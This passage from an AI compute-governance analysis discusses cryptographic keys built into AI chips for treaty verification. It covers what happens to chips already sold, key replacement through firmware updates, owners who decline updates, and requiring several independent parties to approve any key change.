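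Chips already in use are another obstacle. Aarne and Petrie propose that factories put the public keys of the states that approve updates into each device during assembly. If the opening key were permanent too, its first holders could unmask those chips for as long as the chips signed attestations. New chips with a new key would replace them only gradually. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that participating states add features such as location checks and shared control in the third phase of an agreement, because these take time to develop. Every chip sold before then would follow the earlier rules.

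If the key is in the firmware, an update can replace it. But Scher and colleagues warn that owners could decline to update their chips, which is one reason they want inspectors to find chips physically. To give owners a reason to update, the treaty could set a date after which landmark servers reject reports under the old key. A chip without the update would then look suspicious. During the changeover, no chip should encrypt its identity to both keys, or the first holders could read the new reports too.

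Whoever controls the updates could also replace the treaty's key. An export control scheme that might later serve a treaty would therefore need to require from the start that several independent parties approve any change of key. Chipmakers might support such preparations, since *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that they would rather meet one multilateral standard than several national ones. The exporting government has less reason to help, because a clean switch to a treaty would end the access it already has.
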